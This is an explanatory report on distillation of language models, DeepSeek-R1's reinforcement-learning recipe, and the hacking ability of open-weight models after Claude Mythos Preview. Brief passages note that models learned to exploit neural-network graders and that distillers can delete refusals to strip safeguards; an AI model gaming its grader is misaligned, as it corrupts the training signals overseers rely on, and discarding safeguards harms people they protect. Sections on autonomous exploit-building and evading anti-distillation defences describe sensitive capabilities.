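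CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model yet available for the public to download. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told the site that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but accessible to anyone malicious who looked for it. Meta defended its approach as balancing responsibility and openness.

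In a US Senate (2023) letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley accepted that open models let more people find and fix flaws and could stop a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have expected LLaMA to leak and had done little to prepare for it. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. That comparison was a little unfair, since ChatGPT had been through safety training and LLaMA was a raw base model. The misuse they could cite three months after the leak was fairly mild. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app.

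### Alpaca and Vicuna

Ten days after the leak, a Stanford group published Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Alpaca* that academics had no such model to study. They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They showed samples to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model from the same family as ChatGPT, and had it generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

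Five student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error was about seven percentage points either way, and most of the questions were everyday requests, such as writing an email. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. It said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma had replaced decades earlier. The group later took down its public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

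The Vicuna Team (2023), from several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. This cost around $300, and the team didn't have to query OpenAI's models for training data. It then had GPT-4 score Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, giving each answer a mark out of ten. Vicuna got 638 points in total and ChatGPT got 693, so the team announced that Vicuna had more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality.

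The scores made Vicuna seem closer to ChatGPT than it was. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the original LLaMA, LLaMA still got 513 points, about three quarters of ChatGPT's score, even though it often ignored instructions and was hardly usable as an assistant. GPT-4 also preferred ChatGPT's answer to Vicuna's on 55 percent of the questions. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

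The low prices do not include Meta's spending on LLaMA. Training the LLaMA model that Vicuna started from took 135,000 processor-hours. Training Vicuna from it took one day on eight processors, or 192 processor-hours, about 1/700 as much.

### How distillation works

Both groups used distillation, which has three steps:

1. The developer collects prompts. The copy mostly learns what they cover, so, as CNAS (2026) points out, a developer can aim at particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.
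2. The developer sends the prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and records its answers. Vicuna's developers could skip this step because ChatGPT's users had already done it.
3. The developer trains its own model, the student, to predict the recorded answers one token at a time.

In the third step, the student gives some probability, q, to the token that the teacher actually wrote. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

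loss = −ln q(token written)

Distillation originally meant something richer. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who described it in 2015, let the student see the probability, p, that the teacher gave to every possible next token. The student then trained on

loss = −Σ p ln q

with the sum running over all the tokens. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search in this way.

Suppose that after the words "The soup was", the teacher gives "hot" a probability of 60 percent, "warm" 30 percent and "cold" 10 percent. A student trained on the probabilities learns all three from one example, while a student trained only on the text gets a single word, probably "hot", and no sign that "warm" would have been a good choice and "purple" a bad one. The developer could estimate the probabilities by repeating the question, but estimating the 10 percent figure to within two percentage points would take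 about 860 repetitions for one word of one answer.

A student can still learn the same thing from text alone. If the teacher's text is sampled from its probabilities, the loss on that text averages out to the loss on the probabilities themselves over enough examples. This is less efficient, so the developer needs more text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open-source Olmo models at AI2, notes in Interconnects AI's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of closed models can't do the original kind of distillation, because the services don't show them the information it needs. A company distilling its own model has that information.

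### Style without knowledge

In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether models like Alpaca and Vicuna were catching up with ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens. Their main collection combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and public chat channels. For a narrower collection, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of a test called Natural Questions.

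About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated the best imitation as good as ChatGPT or better about 70 percent of the time. The researchers were surprised, and then ran tests that have right answers. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

| Fine-tuning | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
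| 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |
| *ChatGPT itself, for comparison* | *31* | *31* |

The conversations had made both models worse. They also did not improve scores on tests of programming or general knowledge, no matter how many the researchers added, but starting from a larger LLaMA did.

The imitation models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time, and the imitation trained on 150 million tokens did so 81 percent of the time. When ChatGPT was asked the same question again, it used a list 83 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 percent for LLaMA to 98 percent for the imitation. In one example, an imitation explained a machine-learning method with the same kind of overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely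 wrong, which a crowd worker without expertise could easily miss.

Training on the narrow collection closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, but the model probably didn't learn many new facts from 6,000 examples. Natural Questions accepts only an exact answer, so a model that has learned to reply in a few words will score higher without knowing any more. For the same reason, the drop from 20 to 15 may partly reflect ChatGPT's chattier style. Both effects fit the researchers' explanation that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its long initial training and that fine-tuning teaches it how to use that knowledge.

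Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a much better base model was fairly safe from imitation, while companies with equally good base models could easily copy each other's behaviour. They had tested only simple methods on models of up to 13 billion weights. They thought imitators would need either a far larger and more varied collection of answers or a better base model to match ChatGPT broadly, and within two years imitators had both.

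### Copying the working as well as the answer

They also had better material to copy. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, leave a similar record of the commands they ran, the results and what they tried next. A student model trained on these records can learn from an example of each step instead of having to infer the steps from final answers.

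DeepSeek showed how well this can work by using R1 to train Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the training text at about 4 billion tokens in 800,000 examples. That is roughly 27 times as much text as the Berkeley researchers used. AIME is a hard mathematics competition for school students, and MATH is an easier set of competition problems.

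| Model | Weights in use, billions | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student reached 95 percent of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on the two harder tests. The smallest student scored not far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing on GPQA's multiple-choice questions.

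This doesn't really contradict the Berkeley result. Before it was trained on R1's traces, Qwen2.5 had been trained on about 18 times as much text as the LLaMA models, so it had much more knowledge for the traces to draw on. Because the base models and the fine-tuning data both improved, it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the traces.

Companies now protect their models' reasoning traces. OpenAI doesn't show customers the full traces. Google showed Gemini's at first but quickly stopped, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is the likely reason.

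### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had already noticed people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024.

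Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of training on Claude's answers and gave figures for each lab. In June, Anthropic made the same accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, which Euronext reported. Anthropic describes all the accounts used as fraudulent.

| Accused company | Date of accusation | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
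|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | About 24,000 for all three companies | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June |

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted Claude's programming and tool-use skills, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can serve as a training signal, and rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form Chinese censors would accept. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

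Anthropic says it traced the accounts by matching its records to lab employees and, in MiniMax's case, to the company's product plans. Outsiders can't see those records. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. That is a reason for some caution about its conclusions, and less about the number of exchanges, which it is well placed to count.

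Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have responded publicly to the February figures. A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai criticized the American position, arguing that the United States wants to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with its own interests, but this argument does not address whether the copying took place.

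Labs outside China also distill competitors' models. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly". In Interconnects AI's *The distillation panic*, Lambert quotes the exchange and adds that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. He agrees that some Chinese labs abused their access, but he worries that the phrase "distillation attack" will make an ordinary research method look like a crime. OpenAI's terms already banned using its answers to build competing models when Stanford made Alpaca, but for years companies hardly enforced such terms.

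Anthropic also claims that models built this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. The Berkeley study offers some evidence against this, since its imitation models became less toxic as they learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT does. But the study tested only for toxic language, and a developer who doesn't want refusals can delete them from the training text.

### How much distillation contributes

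Lambert estimated how much training text Anthropic's counts represent. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, the worked examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 totaled 20 billion tokens. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 290 to 720 billion tokens.

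Lambert calls DeepSeek's share negligible, and he is probably right. At the top of his range, the 150,000 exchanges come to 3.75 billion tokens, almost as much text as the models distilled from R1 learned from. But those models started without R1's reasoning skills, which DeepSeek already had, so DeepSeek had much less to gain.

The amount of text is only a crude guide to its effect. Researchers have often found that training on a strong teacher's answers makes a student model worse, for reasons they can't predict. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that the best teacher is often a smaller and less famous model. US officials allege that Claude Fable 5 played a large part in Kimi K3, but Lambert doubts this because Fable 5 came out too late.

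In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. An Epoch AI essay includes the guess that distillation makes a lab's compute go several times as far, but probably not ten times. If the true factor were four, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as though it had 40 percent as much.

The essay acknowledges that the evidence for this guess is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of several things its developers did differently. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which the essay assumes is a distilled model, does almost as well as GPT-5 when people vote on their answers, but it is clearly worse on some other tests. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

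Lambert and Epoch AI agree that the main limit is reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever worked more likely next time. The model has to generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the computation, so a lab can't replace them with Claude's transcripts. Copied transcripts help at the start, especially in a field where the lab has nothing of its own. Lambert's example is the physics test CritPt. After that, a lab still has a great deal of work to do before its model matches K3.

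Lambert's estimate has changed. Six days before Anthropic's announcement, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that distillation probably explained a large part of how open models kept up, although it seemed to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. A week later, after seeing Anthropic's figures, he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in what the Chinese labs could do. Nobody outside the labs has the data to settle how much distillation contributes.

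### Whether the labs could have managed without it

Anthropic says that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The number of exchanges measures how much text the labs collected, not how good their models would have been without it. To test Anthropic's claim, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and no lab seems to have published such a test.

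The trouble a company takes to distill another lab's models doesn't prove that it needs them, because companies often take shortcuts when the alternative is merely slower or more expensive. xAI has spent more compute on training than most of its rivals, so it is unlikely to have distilled OpenAI's models because it had no other way to train one.

The accused labs can also train on the outputs of open-weight models instead, or buy the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, reports that leading American labs pay enormous sums for new tasks and that Chinese labs often buy them later at a steep discount. The investor Kevin Xu argues on his blog, Interconnected, that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies with their own data. Moonshot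 could already do reinforcement learning, the expensive later stage of training, itself. According to Interconnects AI, Moonshot's published account of Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, describes reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks.

None of this proves that the labs would have done as well without copying. An account of the later stage of training doesn't show where the first examples came from, and an open-weight teacher may itself have been trained on output from Claude or GPT. Asking a model what it is doesn't settle much either. Some Chinese models say they are Claude, which suggests that Claude's text was in their training data, but a lab could have collected that text by accident, since the web is full of chatbot answers. The substitutes for copying also take time and computing power, and Chinese labs are short of chips. If Epoch AI is roughly right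 about the savings, a lab without distillation would have needed several times as much compute to reach the same point. The labs could most likely have built similar models without copying, but later.

Xu thinks American labs may gain from letting some distillation continue, because a rival that relies on copying never learns the techniques it would need to take the lead. Xu assumes that copying replaces a lab's own research, but Moonshot seems to have done both.

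The American companies may soon provide a partial test of whether distillation is essential to Chinese models. Anthropic published *Distillation defenses* in October 2026 and OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November, according to podcast notes on Radio.dk. If the companies stop most of the copying and the next Chinese models still arrive on schedule, distillation can't have been essential. A delay would be harder to interpret, because in November the US government also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

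## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and disclosed very little about its training. Competitors could not easily distill the model, because OpenAI hid the reasoning that made it good. DeepSeek followed 130 days later with R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. An accompanying paper explained how to train such a model.

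### What OpenAI showed and what it withheld

Before answering, o1 writes a long chain of reasoning in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores on the 2024 AIME, the school mathematics competition. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 9 percent of the problems. The o1 preview available to customers solved 45 percent, and the unreleased full version solved 74 percent. When the full version tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 83 percent.

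OpenAI also published two graphs, one showing that accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and the other that it rose with the computation spent on each answer. Both used a logarithmic scale for computation, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation again. Still, the graphs gave developers evidence that they could improve a model without training a bigger one on more text.

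The improvement was uneven. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reports modest scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. OpenAI's testers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

OpenAI's only statements about o1's training were that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of reasoning and that it needed little data. The company did not disclose the model's size, the algorithm, the practice problems or how it graded answers. Customers saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it withheld the full version for "competitive advantage", for user experience, and so that it could monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable.

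Outsiders couldn't tell whether o1 searched through many lines of reasoning, as AlphaGo Zero searches through moves, or wrote a single long one. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), researchers had only "potentially misleading blog posts" to work from.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are in use for any one token. It first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning without any worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

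1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. Software checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the result with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. There is a separate reward for using the required format.
3. The software compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group.
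4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step uses this formula:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the reward for one answer, and A, called its advantage, determines how strongly training pushes toward or away from it. Suppose the model writes four answers and two are correct. Ignoring the format reward, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

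correct answers: A = (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1

wrong answers: A = (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

If only one of the four answers were correct, it would get +1.73 and the others −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four were correct or all four wrong, every answer's reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from that question.

The weights then change to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

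min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD

ρ is the probability the model now gives the answer, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote it. Clipping keeps ρ within set limits, so that a good answer stops pushing the weights once it has become sufficiently more likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a recent version of itself, and β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, makes the penalty for drifting small.

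Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so training also reinforces the wasted steps in a correct answer. But over millions of answers, useful habits such as checking a result should appear more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

DeepSeek had introduced this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1. The usual alternative is to train a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This takes a lot of computation and works poorly when the first model may later reverse what it has written. Using the group average makes the second model unnecessary, but developers often have to generate far more answers per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

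R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions and about 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had given the model no examples of such answers. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer after 8,200 updates, so some of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

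The method depends on questions that software can mark reliably, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs. It also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning problems, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, switched between English and Chinese, and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek added four steps to make a usable product:

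1. It selected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more readable style, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many new solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole collection.
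4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Neural networks had to grade these, so DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, before the model could learn to exploit them too much.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, report scores after each step:

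| Test | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

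The added steps made the model much better at following instructions and answering general requests, and improved its programming. They did little or nothing for its mathematics and science. R1 scored two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and four points lower on the science questions.

### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. It took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

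| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 80 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Aider (editing code) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

The AIME 2025 result is useful because R1 couldn't have memorized problems that came out after it was trained. R1 was close to o1 on mathematics and contest programming, but clearly behind on factual knowledge. In practical coding, it trailed o1 on Aider but matched it at fixing bugs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that R1 was 12.1 points behind o1 on their own combined score, and that an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025. They also write that nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work, which is probably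 an exaggeration, since people had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025.

R1 was also far cheaper to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

### What the training cost

News reports often gave R1's cost as either $294,000 or about $6 million. The $294,000 covers only the reasoning stage, and the $6 million is roughly the cost of the base model, a cost that *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down.

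| Stage | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The reasoning stage was therefore about 5 percent of the total. Independent checks support DeepSeek's figures, although some commentators suspected the company of understating its costs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula to predict 2.5 million processor-hours for the base model, close to the reported number. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) provides a comparable case for the reasoning stage, listing $530,000 for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, another large Chinese open-weight model.

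These are rental prices for the final runs. They exclude salaries, failed experiments and DeepSeek's earlier trials on a smaller model. A lab starting from nothing would have needed to spend much more than $6 million.

### Rebuilding R1

R1's licence lets anyone train other models on its answers. But DeepSeek published only samples of the training data, and the day after the release Interconnects called open versions of that data essential for further research. A second round of replication began, this time of R1.

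Hugging Face launched Open-R1 within days of R1's release. The project used R1 to solve about 220,000 mathematics problems, and later put together 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on the larger collection, scored about 53 percent on AIME 2024, slightly above the 51 percent that Open-R1 measured for the same-sized model DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Open-R1 had reproduced DeepSeek's distillation, a much easier task than reproducing R1 itself.

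A far smaller dataset also worked surprisingly well. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The reasoning traces came from Google's Gemini, though a later version used R1's instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). When the model tried to stop reasoning, the software could add "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 50 to 57 percent. *s1* reports that the model beat o1-preview by up to 27 percent, but that figure is relative, and the difference on AIME was about 12 percentage points.

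ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a replication of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, in March 2025, along with its code and 17,000 mathematics problems. Their first attempt, using DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, scored 30 percent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent from the same Qwen base model, but its published recipe had evidently left out important details. The replication reached 50 percent after several changes, such as discarding questions on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, since the model learns nothing from these.

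| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Material | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek | Mathematics, programming and science problems | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning, DAPO | 17,000 mathematics problems | 50% |
| Fine-tuning, s1 | 1,000 traces from Gemini | 57% |
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek | 800,000 examples, mostly R1-style reasoning | 72.6% |

s1 started from a version of Qwen that could already follow instructions, so the comparison isn't exact. But at this model size, learning from a stronger model's reasoning clearly worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

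All these projects relied on Qwen, whose original training data is secret. AI2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, made its whole training process public, including the roughly 6 trillion tokens of text used to train the base model. Its reasoning version, with 32 billion weights, scored about 77 percent on AIME 2024, close to R1's score ten months earlier. This version learned partly from traces generated by other open-weight models, so it was not an independent rediscovery.

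DeepSeek's method has remained in use. *Budget Internalization* (2026), from November 2026, applies it to small open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and NVIDIA.

### Why it took only four months

DeepSeek already had a strong base model, which Epoch AI considers most of the difficulty. The group formula shows why this matters. If a model has a 15.6 percent chance of solving a problem, as DeepSeek's did on AIME at the start, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds and gives training something to reinforce. For a model with a 1 percent chance, the figure is only 15 percent. (This treats all problems as equally hard.)

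DeepSeek's failures also suggest that model size matters. When it tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, they became repetitive as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME. Models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially. Size is not the only factor, though. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics reached 22 percent on AIME after reinforcement learning, while the ordinary instruction-following version scored 8 percent.

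Related research was also public before o1. DeepSeek had published its algorithm in February 2024, and Cloutier and colleagues say every major lab was publishing research on using more computation per answer by mid-2024. On the day OpenAI announced o1, Jason Rute wrote in a discussion among theorem-proving researchers, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, 2024), that the approach was "very reminiscent" of methods that already worked in their field. This earlier work explains why DeepSeek had the components ready, but not why no open developer had combined them at this scale before o1.

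Knowing that the approach worked probably helped. After o1, a lab could spend heavily on reinforcement learning with some confidence that it would work, and could treat a failed trial on a small model as a reason to try a larger one. Interconnects argues that a proof of concept is usually enough for a new method to spread. Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, on the same day as R1, which is consistent with both labs responding to o1 four months earlier. But both could also have been building on the same older research, and neither case shows how long they would have taken without o1.

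After OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek still had to rule out several approaches that did not work. It tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's, but text offers vastly more possible continuations than a board game does, and DeepSeek could not train a reliable model to judge unfinished answers. It also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but found that steps were hard to define and mark, and that the model learned to exploit the grader.

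The last possible explanation is copying. In January 2025, the media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them on purpose.

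Those answers may have improved the base model, but they are unlikely to have included o1's reasoning. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, two months before the o1 preview, and OpenAI never showed customers the full reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that improved on AIME also predates o1. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek had no need to copy. DAPO's results support his view, since it got large gains from problems and automatic checking alone. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". DeepSeek disclosed its method but not its training data, so outsiders still can't check how much OpenAI's answers contributed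 to the base model.

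## Claude Mythos and the hacking ability of open-weight models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. The company did not release it publicly and offered it only for defensive work (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). It was about as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks, though probably still behind in other kinds of hacking.

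### Why Anthropic restricted the model

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code that uses it, for example to read the files on someone's computer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also reports a big jump in the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines several tests.

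Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) reports that the company worried about attacks on the software behind banks, hospitals, power supplies and transport, and wanted software companies, researchers and governments to repair as much of it as possible before then. Anthropic therefore gave the model to a coalition called Project Glasswing, whose members include AWS, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and seven others, according to Generative AI Newsletter's *Anthropic's new AI too dangerous to release*.

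Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. The browser maker Mozilla reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that an early version of Mythos Preview led it to 271 vulnerabilities, all of which it fixed in Firefox 150 that April. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February model, had led to 22 fixes, although the two searches may not have covered the same code.

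Mozilla concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argues that an attacker needs only one flaw, and could always spend months of expert work looking for one that automated tools had missed. If a model can find every flaw a human expert can, the software's maker can cheaply find them too. The argument is most convincing for a company like Mozilla, which has a security team and had the model before attackers had anything similar.

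### The British estimate

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of how long defenders would keep that advantage. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released months earlier.

They first used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding vulnerabilities or breaking encryption. Eighteen are suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and 25 for someone with one to three years in the field. Another 19 require three to ten years, and the other eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

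GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This was true at all four difficulty levels, so successes on easy tasks weren't just making up for failures on hard ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been among the best at hacking.

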